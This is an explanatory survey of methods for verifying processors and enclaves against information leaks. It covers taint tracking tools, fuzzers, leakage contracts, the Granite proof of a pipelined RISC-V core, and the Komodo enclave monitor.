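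Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved a timing-sensitive noninterference theorem for the core of ChiselFlow's intermediate language. If the checker accepts a circuit without downgrades (declassifications or endorsements), then two runs that look the same to an observer at the start will look the same in every later clock cycle.

The researchers list 38 downgraded expressions in HyperFlow's code, such as the memory addresses a program uses, because addresses affect cache timing. Any forbidden flow must pass through one of these, so a reviewer has a short list to inspect. The compiler checks that each downgrade is nonmalleable, but the researchers left for later work a proof that these checks give the expected guarantee for the whole circuit. They also did not extend the theorem to programs written in HyperFlow's instruction set. In one case, a pending cache operation can affect timing when the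 security level drops, and software must flush the cache first to prevent that leak.

These protections added about 17% to the logic on a reprogrammable chip, mostly for storing and comparing labels, and HyperFlow and Rocket both met the target clock rate of 25 MHz. Multiplication caused most of the slowdown, because Rocket multiplies some pairs of numbers faster than others, while HyperFlow always takes as long as the slowest case. A benchmark that does little except multiply needed about 70% more cycles per instruction. Quicksort needed less than 1% more, and the average increase over eight benchmarks was 12.4%. These figures exclude the time needed to clear caches and predictors when the processor switches between security levels, which the researchers expected to be small because switches are tens of milliseconds apart.

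### Taint logic for whole operations

Most existing designs are written in ordinary Verilog or a similar language, and rewriting them with labels would take a lot of work. *Register Transfer Level Information Flow Tracking for Provably Secure Hardware Design* introduced RTLIFT, a tool that adds taint logic directly to the source code. It turns each "if" into multiplexers, so a branch on a secret becomes a multiplexer with a tainted select signal. Engineers can choose more or less precise rules for each kind of operation. Checking a design this way was more than five times as fast as doing it gate by gate.

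A related tool, Clepsydra, gives each signal a second mark for timing. According to Hu and colleagues, this mark is set when a tainted value determines whether a register is updated. Engineers can then distinguish a result whose value depends on a secret from one whose arrival time does. This is useful for the PIN comparator, because its answer is allowed to depend on the PIN but its timing is not. Clepsydra can formally prove either that a design has a timing leak or that its execution time is constant.

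*CellIFT* (Solt, Gras and Razavi, 2022) bases its information-flow tracking rules on cells, which are simple operations such as additions, comparisons and multiplexers. Synthesis tools and simulators already break designs down into cells. The number of cell types is limited, so a tool with a rule for each type can handle any design.

Consider the multiplexer that caused a false alarm at gate level. It outputs a when the select signal s is 0 and b when s is 1 (the reverse of the earlier convention, which makes no difference here). CellIFT's rule for each output bit is

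y_t = (a_t or b_t, whichever s selects) + s_t·(a_t + b_t + (a ⊕ b)),

where a ⊕ b is 1 if a and b differ. The first part passes on the taint of the selected input. The second part says that a tainted select signal matters only if an input is tainted or the two inputs differ. If a and b are both an untainted 1, every term is 0 and the output stays untainted. The false alarm disappears because the rule treats the multiplexer as a unit.

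The exact rule for an adder is also simple. It compares two sums, one computed with every tainted bit set to 0 and the other with every tainted bit set to 1. An output bit is tainted if the sums differ at that position or if either input bit there is tainted. For example, if the numbers are 0001 and 010?, where the question mark is a tainted bit, the sums are 0101 and 0110, so only the last two bits of the result are tainted. The secret may cause a carry into the second-last position, but both numbers have a 0 there, so the carry goes no further. A cruder rule would taint all four bits.

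A simulator can do each of these additions in one step, whereas a gate-level tool has to simulate tracking logic for every gate in the adder. According to the *CellIFT* project page, the method can therefore handle the most complex publicly available processor designs. Large memories remain a problem. *HybriDIFT*, a later project, reports that existing tools spend a lot of effort precisely tracking indirect flows inside memories, which seems to serve no purpose.

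CellIFT has since become available in CIRCT, a set of open-source hardware tools within LLVM, whose software many compilers use. CIRCT's *Instrumenting a Verilog Design with CellIFT* explains how to add CellIFT's taint logic to any Verilog design.

### The cost of precision

Even with whole-operation rules, precise tracking is slow. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured CellIFT on six open-source RISC-V designs. On the largest, a version of BOOM with 136,000 cells, the taint logic increased the number of cells to 5.8 times the original and made simulation 144 times slower. Less precise rules would be faster but would raise more false alarms, which take time to check.

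CEGAR-T is a tool that looks for the parts of a design that need precise taint rules. It starts with crude rules and one taint bit per word, instead of one per bit, and runs random test programs. When taint reaches an output it should not reach, the tool replays the run with precise rules. If the alarm disappears, a solver chooses a small set of cells whose rules need improving, and the tool makes each rule only as precise as necessary to remove that alarm. Then it runs more programs. On the largest BOOM design, this took 19 rounds and changed 751 cells. Across the six designs, simulation was on average 35 times slower with CellIFT than without taint logic, and 1.8 times slower with CEGAR-T.

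CEGAR-T also catches the false alarms that remain even when each cell's own rule is exact. It takes the run that caused the alarm, keeps its public inputs fixed, and uses a solver to check whether any other secret would have changed the output. This again compares two runs, but only for one set of public inputs. The check is slow, so the tool uses it only after the precise replay has failed to clear the alarm.

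The evaluation tested the processors for leaks but did not prove that they had none. For each processor, the researchers simulated 200,000 random programs of 50 instructions, marked the contents of the registers as secret, and watched the signal that shows when an instruction finishes. They used only instructions that should take the same time regardless of the data. When they included other instructions, the tool quickly found real leaks.

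### Proofs about instructions in real processors

𝜇CFI, published in 2024, combines CellIFT with a model checker to get unbounded proofs. It checks that an instruction's operands cannot affect the program counter's value, or the cycle in which that value changes, except where the instruction set allows it. A multiplication that takes longer for some numbers fails the check because it delays the next instruction, and an addition that can send the processor to the wrong address also fails. The check therefore covers both timing leaks, which threaten confidentiality, and hijacked programs, which threaten integrity.

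The project page *𝜇CFI* describes a tool that taints an instruction's operands and uses a model checker to look for any way the taint can reach the program counter. The instruction's result will also be tainted, and a later instruction may legitimately use it in a branch, so the researchers declassify data that travels by the known routes, through the registers or through the paths that forward a result directly to the next instruction. Any taint that still reaches the program counter has come by a route that the instruction set does not describe. With declassification, the proof covers an instruction in programs of any length.

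Branches need a different rule because they are supposed to change the program counter according to their operands. For example, a program that checks a password must be able to branch on the result. But the operands should decide only whether the branch is taken, and their values should not become the address of the next instruction. The researchers can check this with CellDFT, their second version of CellIFT, which follows data as it is copied or calculated but ignores its influence through control signals.

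The model checker proved that many instructions have the property. The researchers also proved that Scarv, an open-source processor, runs its special cryptographic instructions in constant time. These proofs are about the RTL and hold for any number of cycles.

Ibex, the processor inside OpenTitan, leaked register data and broke the constant-time rule in every configuration. Its developers fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. In a customized configuration of Ibex, branches could also divert a program to an address an attacker controlled. Kronos, another open-source processor, had timing leaks and two kinds of hijacking. One came from "addi", an instruction that adds a constant to a register. The other occurred because jumps and branches read a register belonging to an older instruction.

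An instruction that passes the check can still contribute to a leak. If a program branches on a secret, its timing will depend on the secret even on a processor where every instruction passes, because the instruction set allows branches to affect the program counter. Programmers have to avoid such branches themselves. The property also doesn't cover a secret that reaches an output pin without affecting the program counter.

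### Testing OpenTitan

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, a component that checks the rest of a device and stores its most important secrets. Andres Meza, Francesco Restuccia, Jason Oberg, Dominic Rizzo and Ryan Kastner tested part of it with Radix, Cycuity's commercial simulation tool for tracking information flow. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) summarizes their study.

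They chose the controller for the one-time programmable memory, where a bit can't be changed back once it is set. The memory holds data for secure boot, attestation, and the steps that take a chip from the factory into service. Someone who could read or influence this data might be able to start unauthorized software or produce false attestations, so protecting it involves both confidentiality and integrity.

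The researchers began with OpenTitan's documents, which list its assets and the attackers it should resist. From these they worked out what the controller must guarantee and wrote it as formal properties. Each property specifies a source, a destination and the conditions under which information may travel between them. They then simulated the controller with taint logic and looked for violations. They found a potential weakness that could leak information, traced its cause and proposed a repair, and the OpenTitan team issued a patch.

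Ordinary simulation could have missed a weakness like this. Hu and colleagues give the example of a benchmark encryption circuit containing a hardware Trojan that sends the key out through an antenna. An ordinary simulation shows the antenna signal switching on and off but doesn't connect this activity with the key. With taint logic, the simulator also shows when the signal carries information about the key, even while the signal is 0 and the antenna seems idle.

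The researchers tested the OpenTitan properties by simulation, so the repaired controller may still have other flaws. Hu and colleagues note that a related version of Radix runs on hardware emulators, which imitate the design on reprogrammable chips. Emulation is typically at least ten times as fast as simulation and can include the device's software, so engineers can run many more tests. A model checker could cover all inputs, but on a large design it may run for days, use hundreds of gigabytes of memory and still not finish.

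### Fuzzing with taint

Fuzzing helps with designs that are too large to prove secure. A hardware fuzzer generates programs, runs them on a simulated processor, and makes new programs from those that cause unusual behaviour. To find ordinary bugs, it compares the processor's results with those of a reference model. *Advanced Hybrid Hardware Fuzzing* (Chen, Muttathil and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison misses timing leaks, because they leave the results correct. Counting how many lines of the design have run also helps little, because the count doesn't show where secrets have gone.

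Taint tracking can signal when a leak occurs. The tool Phantom Trails taints memory that a program has no right to read and reports a leak at its source. It does not have to construct a complete attack like those Tang and colleagues built for SonicBOOM, but the tracking greatly reduces the number of programs it can run. Another tool, MileSan, compares taint in the software with taint in the hardware and can find both Spectre-like flaws and instructions whose timing depends on data.

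Taint can also guide the search. Specure first analyses the source code for paths by which hidden processor state might reach registers that software can read, then favours programs that exercise more of them. WhisperFuzz follows timing in a similar way, and can identify the part of the design that causes a delay.

*DejaVuzz* (2025) reports, however, that CellIFT's taint can spread too far to be useful in a processor that executes instructions out of order. The processor keeps a list of unfinished instructions. When an instruction that uses a secret finishes, it taints part of this list, and the taint then spreads to entries for other instructions. Many of the resulting alarms are unrelated to any usable leak. DejaVuzz therefore uses a differential form of tracking to search for Spectre-like flaws.

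Engineers also combine fuzzing with formal tools. HyPFuzz, for example, uses a formal tool to find a program that reaches a part of the processor that random programs rarely reach, and starts fuzzing from there. PGTest instead uses information-flow tracking to prepare properties for a formal tool to check, a method that has found hardware Trojans. In both cases, the fuzzer or tracker narrows the problem enough for the formal tool to solve it.

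Chen and colleagues conclude that most taint-guided fuzzers look for only one class of flaw and slow down simulation considerably. Many also need access to the processor's internal signals. Researchers have this access for open-source designs such as Rocket, BOOM and OpenTitan, but manufacturers often restrict it for commercial processors.

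## Can a processor be proved free of timing leaks?

The 𝜇CFI proofs cover individual instructions, so programmers must still avoid branching on secrets. Guaranteeing that a whole program doesn't leak secrets takes two proofs: one that the hardware leaks no more than programmers expect, and one that the program keeps secrets out of anything the hardware leaks. Both proofs need the same written statement of what the hardware may leak, which instruction sets such as RISC-V and x86 don't provide. They specify how each instruction changes the registers and memory but not how long it takes, which leaves designers free to add caches, pipelines and branch prediction.

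### Why correct results are not enough

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) compares several short programs that handle a secret. One waits for 1 second if the secret is true and 100 seconds if it is false, which leaks the secret on any reasonable processor. Another multiplies a public number by a secret one. Its timing reveals whether the secret is zero only if the processor's multiplier finishes early when an operand is zero.

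A third program reads memory at a secret address and then at an address the attacker chooses. On a simple processor without a cache, both reads may always take the same time. With a cache, the second read is fast if the two addresses lie in the same block of memory. An attacker who tries different addresses can work out which block contains the secret address, which with 32-byte blocks reveals all but the last five bits of that address.

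Hardware designers can't prevent every timing leak, and programmers can't prevent the rest without knowing the hardware. Manufacturers don't publish enough detail for programmers to do this, and a future processor may include an optimization that causes a previously safe program to leak.

For years cryptographers relied on a set of rules called constant-time programming. A program must not branch on a secret, use a secret as a memory address, or pass a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its operands. Its running time may still vary with public data.

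Spectre showed that a program can follow these rules and still leak. Suppose a program checks that an index lies within an array before it reads the array. The program never reads a secret stored beyond the array's end if its instructions run in order, but a processor that wrongly guesses the outcome of the check reads the secret and can leak it through the cache. In Meltdown, disclosed at the same time, the processor briefly uses data from a forbidden load before it raises an exception. A proof of functional correctness would not rule out either attack, because both leave the registers and memory exactly as the instruction set requires.

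Closing one known channel at a time hasn't worked well either. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of L1TF, an attack that read another program's data from the first-level cache. Intel responded by clearing that cache whenever the processor switched between programs. Researchers then extracted data from small buffers beside the cache, which Intel's fix had not cleared.

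### Leakage contracts

A leakage contract lists, for each instruction, everything that may influence observable timing. For example, the contract for constant-time programming lists the outcome of each branch, the address of each memory access and the operands of each variable-time instruction. A contract trace records the listed facts as a program runs, one instruction at a time, on a simple model of the instruction set.

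Let p stand for the program and its public data, and s for the secret data. C(p, s) is the contract trace, and H(p, s) is what an observer of the hardware sees in each clock cycle. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all p, s and s′,

C(p, s) = C(p, s′) implies H(p, s) = H(p, s′).

In words, if two secrets give the same contract trace, they must also give the same cycle-by-cycle hardware trace. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) calls this property contractual noninterference, although its basic definition covers only programs whose contract trace is the same for every secret. The version above also covers programs whose contract trace reveals part of a secret, and it allows the hardware to reveal only that part. This is like the declassification condition in the PIN example, with the contract specifying the permitted releases.

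If a program's contract trace doesn't depend on its secrets and the processor satisfies the contract, the hardware trace doesn't depend on the secrets either. Programmers can therefore work without knowing the processor's internals, and hardware designers without knowing which programs it will run.

A contract can list too little or too much. Reineke describes a processor whose divider takes one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise. A contract that lists only the number being divided fails, because the divisors 0 and 42 give the same contract trace but different timing. The contract holds if it also lists the divisor, or just whether the divisor is 0 or 1. The second version is more useful because it lets programs divide by a secret known to be larger than 1. A contract that listed every operand of every instruction would also hold for this processor, but no program could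 then safely compute with secrets.

Cryptographic software has relied on contracts that some processors don't satisfy. Lau and colleagues give the example of HACL*, a formally verified cryptographic library. It assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, but the time varies on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors.

Arm and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V has extensions with a similar guarantee. Reineke points out that these guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution. How to express the guarantees precisely as leakage contracts is still an open research question.

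### Checking two copies of a processor

The formula compares four runs, two on the simple instruction-level model and two on the processor. When Tan and colleagues gave all four to a model checker, it did not verify any of their secure designs within seven days, so practical methods have to reduce the work.

One of the earliest methods, Unique Program Execution Checking (UPEC), leaves out the two instruction-level models. As *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains, UPEC uses two copies of the RTL that start in the same state except for the confidential data. It then checks whether that difference can affect an attacker's program. UPEC starts from a symbolic state that represents every possible history, whereas a bounded model check usually starts from one known state, such as reset. A UPEC proof about a few cycles therefore applies at any point in the processor's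 operation. The symbolic state can also include situations that never occur, which engineers may have to exclude by supplying invariants.

*Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) reports tests of its method, UPEC, on variants of Rocket, the in-order processor from which HyperFlow was later built. UPEC found all the vulnerabilities in these variants. It also found that the original Rocket design's memory protection did not comply with the instruction set.

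*VeriCHERI* (2024), which adapts UPEC to processors whose pointers carry access permissions, describes the method's two kinds of alert. A P-alert means protected data has reached an internal buffer, and an L-alert means the data has affected state that programs can see. In the original Rocket, with the secret in the cache, 23 registers caused P-alerts. A P-alert alone doesn't prove a leak, so engineers have to investigate where the data could go next.

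The original method, UPEC, looks for leaks of secrets that an attacker's program should never obtain. Cryptographic programs process secrets legitimately, so *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) extends UPEC to find instructions whose timing depends on their data. Programmers can then write constant-time code with the remaining instructions, which the method certifies.

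*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) introduced LeaVe, the first tool to check RTL against a leakage contract for an instruction set. Engineers write the contract as a small monitoring circuit that outputs the information the contract allows to leak. A second monitor outputs what the attacker can see. In the experiments, this was the cycle in which each instruction commits, meaning its result becomes final.

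LeaVe attaches the contract monitor to the processor and reads it whenever an instruction commits. If the processor implements the instruction set correctly, its registers and memory at those moments match the simple model's, so both would produce the same contract trace. Wang and colleagues proved this, which lets the tool compare two machines instead of four. On a simple two-stage processor, this cut the checking time from 33 hours to less than two.

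To obtain an unbounded proof, LeaVe looks for invariants that relate the two copies, such as "both program counters are equal". It starts with a pool of candidates and removes any that a clock cycle can make false, until the rest hold from each cycle to the next. Then it checks whether they guarantee equal timing. The contract records a multiplication's operands only when the multiplication commits, but a slow multiplication delays the pipeline before then, so LeaVe also has to look a few cycles ahead in the contract trace.

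Wang and colleagues applied LeaVe to three in-order RISC-V processors: DarkRISCV, the educational processor Sodor, and Ibex. The most complex cases took just under 25 hours.

Out-of-order processors are harder to verify. They start an instruction as soon as its operands are available, even if earlier instructions haven't finished, so many more instructions can affect each other's timing. Tan and colleagues found that LeaVe could neither prove security nor find bugs in a simplified out-of-order processor they had built. Their own method, Contract Shadow Logic, also compares two copies of the processor. Engineers add a circuit to each copy that reconstructs its contract trace from the instructions it commits. This shadow logic doesn't change the processor's behaviour, and engineers remove it before synthesis. Tan and colleagues argue that processor designers will find shadow logic easier to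 write than invariants, because it resembles their normal work.

The evaluation covered one in-order processor, three out-of-order processors and five added defences. The observer could see the addresses on the memory bus and the cycle in which each instruction committed. The evaluation used the constant-time contract and a sandboxing contract, which covers untrusted programs that never load a secret into a register when executed in order. With a commercial model checker, the method proved the security of every secure design that the four-machine approach had failed to prove.

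### What if the processor makes mistakes?

UPEC, LeaVe and Contract Shadow Logic all assume that the processor executes instructions correctly. If it doesn't, it can pass verification and still leak.

Suppose a program adds a secret to a register, clears the register and then multiplies its contents by 5. The multiplier's timing depends on the register's value, and the contract lists that value. The program should be safe, because the register always holds 0 when the multiplication starts. But if a design error makes the clear instruction do nothing, the processor multiplies the secret by 5, and the timing reveals something about the secret.

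A contract monitor on a correct instruction-level model would record 0 in both runs, so the contract traces would match. The timing would still differ, so the model checker would report a violation. A monitor on the faulty processor records the secret instead, which makes the contract traces differ. The tool then treats the program as one that is allowed to leak and ignores this pair of runs.

Engineers can prove functional correctness separately, using established methods. However, Lau and colleagues know of no work that has combined a correctness proof and a leakage proof into a single theorem about a processor. They expect this to be difficult because the leading correctness proofs relate the processor to its instruction set more loosely than the leakage proofs require.

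### Finding the contract automatically

Someone also has to write the contract, which requires detailed knowledge of the processor's optimizations. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) presents LeaSyn, a tool that automates much of this work.

The user supplies a template listing facts that an instruction might leak, such as the value of an operand or whether it is zero. LeaSyn simulates pairs of short programs and records which pairs differ in timing. An optimizer then selects a set of facts, the contract, that distinguishes every pair that differed in timing and as few of the other pairs as possible. A bounded model check looks for leaks the contract has missed and adds any it finds to the tests. When it finds no more, LeaVe attempts an unbounded proof.

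For the processor with the early-finishing divider, for instance, LeaSyn might first propose a contract that lists only whether the divisor is 0. The model checker could return the divisors 1 and 5 as a counterexample, and LeaSyn would then add whether the divisor is 1 to the contract.

The researchers derived contracts for six processors, starting with about 128,000 tests for each. In the table, precision is the share of test pairs with different contract traces that also differed in timing. A low value means the contract lists more than the processor leaks.

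| Processor | Total hours | Facts listed | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | 44.7 | 8 | 0.998 |
| DarkRISCV, three stages | 23.8 | 8 | 0.999 |
| Sodor, two stages | 3.3 | 8 | 0.998 |
| Ibex, small | 25.0 | 24 | 0.999 |
| Ibex with a cache | 24.3 | 27 | 0.579 |
| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | 28.3 | 24 | 0.999 |

LeaVe's final proof took most of the time in every case. DarkRISCV and Sodor leaked only through branches and jumps. The Ibex contracts also include whether a divisor is zero and whether memory accesses are aligned, among other facts. With the variable-time multiplier, the contract includes the approximate size of one operand, so a constant-time program must not use a secret as that operand.

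The low precision for Ibex with a cache comes from the template. This cache holds only one block and reveals whether consecutive accesses use the same address. The template could not express that, so LeaSyn listed the full address of every load. This imprecision matters little to constant-time programmers, because they already keep secrets out of addresses.

LeaSyn still depends on people to write the template. For the final proofs, the researchers also reused invariants they had written by hand for LeaVe.

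### Granite: correctness and secrecy in one proof

Granite proves a processor's correctness and the absence of timing leaks together, so it doesn't have to assume that the processor is correct. Lau and colleagues developed it in the proof assistant Rocq and released it as a preprint in July 2026. Their main example is a four-stage pipelined processor with branch prediction, exceptions, interrupts, and input and output. In every clock cycle, the observer sees the wires that coordinate data transfers with external devices.

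Ordinary correctness proofs show that a processor does only what its instruction set permits. This isn't enough for secrecy, because a system that is allowed to choose its output could always choose to output its secret, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example. Interrupts cause the same problem. An interrupt is an external signal that makes the processor pause its program and run a handler, and the instruction set may let the processor choose after which instruction to pause. A processor that pauses immediately when a secret bit is 1, and one instruction later when it is 0, obeys the instruction set but leaks the bit.

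In Granite, a function called the driver makes the choices that must not depend on secrets, such as when to accept an interrupt. It receives only public information and the facts listed in the contract. A second function, the witness, may use secrets. It chooses values that the receiving device should ignore, such as the value on a data wire when the "valid" signal is off.

The timing requirement is that some fixed function f satisfies

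H(p, s) = f(p, C(p, s)) for all p and s.

The hardware trace must therefore be computable by some function f from public information and the contract trace. If two secrets give the same contract trace, f gives the same hardware trace for both, so contractual noninterference follows. The contract doesn't specify f, so designers can choose how long each operation takes.

A small multiplier illustrates how to prove that timing depends only on the information listed in the contract. The multiplier takes one cycle if either operand is zero and a fixed, larger number of cycles otherwise. Its contract lists only whether an operand is zero. Lau and colleagues compare the multiplier with a shadow copy that receives this information instead of the operands. The shadow copy multiplies zeros if an operand is zero, and numbers whose bits are all ones otherwise. If both copies always finish in the same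 cycle, the multiplier's timing depends only on whether an operand is zero.

If a designer added another shortcut, for multiplication by 1, the real multiplier would finish 1 × 7 sooner than 6 × 7, but the shadow copy would receive the same information in both cases. The copy could not match both finishing times, whatever numbers it used, so the proof would fail.

### A processor that runs without the secrets

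The proof for the whole processor uses a shadow core, a copy of the real core that exists only in the proof. Its data memory starts with dummy values such as zeros. The shadow core runs the same public program as the real core and makes the same branch predictions, because only public information updates the predictors.

Before the execute stage, the two cores behave alike, although their registers contain different data. At that stage, the shadow core's dummy values would give wrong results, so it takes three facts from the contract trace: whether a branch is taken, which address a load or store uses, and whether a multiplier operand is zero. The researchers then prove the invariant that the two cores always have the same instructions in the same pipeline stages, the same predictor state, and the same history of memory requests apart from the data being stored, so their timing is identical.

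The shadow core must not receive these facts too early. The pipeline holds several instructions at once and may discard some after a wrong guess, but the contract trace includes only instructions the program actually executes. Lau and colleagues define an instruction's visibility point as the cycle in which it becomes certain to commit. From then on, no earlier branch, exception or interrupt can cancel it, and the shadow core can use the instruction's entry in the contract trace.

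This requirement excludes Spectre. If a wrongly predicted load used a secret address and changed the timing, the shadow core would need that address to match the timing. The load never commits, so its address never appears in the contract trace, and the proof cannot succeed. The requirement covers any internal structure that might reveal the address, including ones no attacker has thought of using.

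The demonstration processor has only a mild version of this problem. It predicts which instructions to fetch, but an instruction leaves the decode queue for execution only after all earlier ones have committed, so the processor never loads data speculatively. In a separate example, Lau and colleagues specify a processor that may issue speculative loads, as long as neither the decision to load nor the address depends on secrets.

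Granite's proofs are modular, so researchers can verify a multiplier or branch predictor separately and then reuse the result in any processor proof that relies on the same specification. Adding branch predictors to the processor took less than a day and required no changes to the specification. Adding interrupts took more work because it changed the contract and moved the visibility point later. The researchers also verified a three-stage processor with a different design, which required no significant changes to the contract but a largely new main proof.

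### The missing line in the contract

Lau and colleagues began with the usual constant-time contract, which listed load and store addresses, branch conditions and whether a multiplier operand was zero. They could not complete the proof because the contract was faulty.

The problem concerned the RISC-V control registers mie, which controls what types of interrupt are enabled, and mtvec, which holds the address of the interrupt handler. A program could write a secret to mtvec without breaking the constant-time rules. At the next interrupt, the processor would jump to an address that depended on the secret, and everything it did from then on could depend on the secret too. A secret in mie could determine whether the interrupt happened.

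The researchers extended the contract to include writes to both registers, so constant-time programs must keep secrets out of them. Earlier work on verified constant-time software for RISC-V had missed this leak because it dealt only with the instruction set and never had to match the contract to a processor.

### An encryption program on the proved processor

To connect software to the processor proof, Lau and colleagues wrote a tool that checks whether a compiled program is constant-time. It steps through the program and marks each register and memory byte as either secret or a known public value. It rejects the program if a secret would determine a branch, an address or the timing of an instruction. Writing the tool and proving in Rocq that it never accepts an unsafe program took about two days. The tool also rejects some safe programs and doesn't support interrupt handlers or most infinite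 loops.

They then compiled an existing C implementation of Salsa20, an encryption algorithm, with standard tools. They marked all data memory as secret, including the key and the message. The analysis accepted the program in under a second. Combined with the processor proof, this produced a single theorem in Rocq that the observed wires behave identically in every clock cycle, whatever the secret data is.

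This result doesn't require trusting the compiler, because the analysis examined the compiled program. The leakage contract is also outside the trusted computing base, since the final theorem doesn't mention it. For secrecy, the contract only has to be good enough to connect the two proofs. If it listed too little, the processor proof would fail, as it did for mtvec, and if it listed too much, the analysis might reject the program.

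The Salsa20 theorem covers only timing. It doesn't show that the program encrypts correctly, and because the observer doesn't see the data wires, the theorem doesn't restrict what data the program sends.

### What Granite takes on trust

Without a software proof, a reviewer has to read Granite's contract, which is about 700 lines long and specifies what instructions do and what they may leak. Lau and colleagues consider this easier to audit than labels in the hardware code. A reviewer of HyperFlow must understand the circuit well enough to judge each downgraded expression, whereas Granite's contract refers only to instructions. The processor's code doesn't need review, because the proof covers it.

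Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust Rocq's proof checker, the definition of what the observer sees, and the models of the memory and the outside world. The memory model makes the substantial assumption that response times depend only on addresses and other public information, not on stored values. Lau and colleagues did not verify a memory system with caches, so they have not shown that a real one behaves this way.

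They designed the processor in Quartz, a small hardware language defined inside Rocq. A 200-line program translates the design into SystemVerilog, a newer version of Verilog, and nobody has proved this translation correct. Open-source tools synthesized the main circuit for a reprogrammable chip, but the researchers did not build it into a complete system and test it after synthesis.

The processor supports only a small selection of RISC-V instructions, runs a single hardware thread on one shared clock and cannot modify its own program. The proof covers only timing measured in whole clock cycles, not timing differences within a cycle, power consumption or attacks that require physical access. Two earlier projects, Notary and Parfait, also proved correctness and confidentiality from software down to circuits, but only for particular programs on particular processors. Granite's processor theorem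 covers every program written in its instruction set.

### How far do the proofs reach?

Granite's processor and the cores that LeaVe and LeaSyn have verified all execute instructions in order. Fast commercial processors execute them out of order, and verification results for such designs are much narrower.

The open-source processor BOOM can't satisfy the usual contracts in its original form because it leaks. Tang and colleagues found Spectre flaws in its SonicBOOM version. A proof therefore requires a modified design. According to Tan and colleagues, a later version of UPEC proved BOOM secure when it was modified to use a conservative defence, which delays every load until the processor has resolved all earlier branches. They call this a breakthrough but note that the proof relies on that defence. Less restrictive defences, which slow the processor less, would require new invariants.

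Contract Shadow Logic applies to different defences without this extra work, and it found attacks on BOOM that came from several kinds of wrong guess. UPEC detects attacks only from the kinds of wrong guess that the engineer has identified beforehand. But Reineke lists only Sodor and a simple out-of-order processor as designs proved with Contract Shadow Logic, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that more complex processors remain difficult.

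Another tool, VeloCT, can handle BOOM by proving a weaker property. It identifies instructions that can safely process secrets, but it excludes every branch and memory instruction, even when their operands are public. Few useful programs could avoid all of those instructions.

Researchers can still test larger designs against a contract. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (Geier, Hajipour and Reineke, 2025) describes a fuzzer that generates a program with two sets of data and checks that the contract traces match. It then simulates two copies of the processor and compares when the program finishes on each. The fuzzer favours programs that make the copies' internal registers differ in new ways, since these differences may eventually affect timing.

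With this guidance, the fuzzer reached about twice as many patterns of differing registers on Rocket. On BOOM, greater coverage helped it find leaks sooner. Geier and colleagues left out multiplication instructions because their variable timing would have produced violations almost immediately. They consider Rocket likely to satisfy the contract they tested.

For commercial processors, outside researchers run similar tests on finished chips. Reineke describes how one such tool, Revizor, found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. He thinks the manufacturers probably couldn't verify these designs with current algorithms either, even with full access to the RTL. As an alternative to faster algorithms, he suggests designing processors around a leakage contract from the start, but he says engineers don't yet have a method for this.

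## What does a verified enclave monitor guarantee?

The proofs so far concern circuits and the instructions they execute. Isolating memory also takes software, because a processor can stop a program from reading a page (a block of memory, typically 4 kilobytes) only if some privileged program specifies which pages to protect. On an ordinary computer the operating system does this, so whoever controls it can read everything in memory. An enclave should stay private even then, so something other than the operating system must record which pages belong to which enclave and reject any request that would violate those assignments.

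Intel gave this job to the processor. The operating system builds and runs enclaves with instructions called Software Guard Extensions (SGX), while the processor keeps a table of each protected page's owner and use. The instruction that adds a page to an enclave has to check that the page is free and the enclave is in the right state, prevent other cores from changing either one, and update two data structures. *Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) compares the complexity of the whole mechanism to that of a microkernel. Outsiders can't inspect the circuits and microcode that implement SGX, and Intel can't change them quickly. Intel specified a second version of SGX in October 2014, but three years later it had not announced a processor that would include it.

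Intel verified two mathematical models of SGX, but Ferraiuolo and colleagues found no formal link between these models and the real implementation, in which Intel had already patched at least one vulnerability. In *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017) defined an idealized enclave platform and proved that it provides confidentiality, integrity and reliable measurement of an enclave's contents. They then proved that models of SGX and of Sanctum, a modified RISC-V processor from MIT, behave like the ideal platform against certain kinds of attacker. These proofs can expose flaws in a design but not in its implementation. Sanctum, for example, relies on an unverified monitor of about 5,000 lines of C++.

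Komodo is a research prototype that does the work of SGX's instructions in an enclave monitor, a small privileged program. The monitor is short enough to verify down to its assembly code, and replacing it doesn't require a new processor.

### From empty pages to attestation

For each page in a protected region of memory, Komodo's monitor records whether the page is free, what it is for, and which enclave owns it. The operating system always chooses the pages and makes a request, which the monitor checks against its record.

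To create an enclave, the operating system supplies two free pages, one for the enclave's basic record and one for its top-level page table, which helps translate a program's addresses into physical ones. The operating system then adds lower-level page tables, data pages with their initial contents, and at least one thread with a starting address. It can also give the enclave access to unprotected pages for exchanging messages with the outside.

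As the operating system adds protected data pages and threads to an enclave, the monitor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of their contents, addresses and permissions. A "finalise" call fixes the hash as the enclave's measurement, and the enclave can run only after this call. The operating system can build any enclave, but a different program or layout gives a different hash.

When an interrupt arrives, the monitor saves the enclave's registers in protected memory and reports to the operating system only that an interrupt occurred. If the enclave's program fails, the operating system receives only an error code. This closes a leak in SGX, where a malicious operating system can cause page faults and learn about an enclave's secrets by seeing which pages it tries to use. To reclaim an enclave's memory, the operating system must first stop the enclave permanently and then remove its pages.

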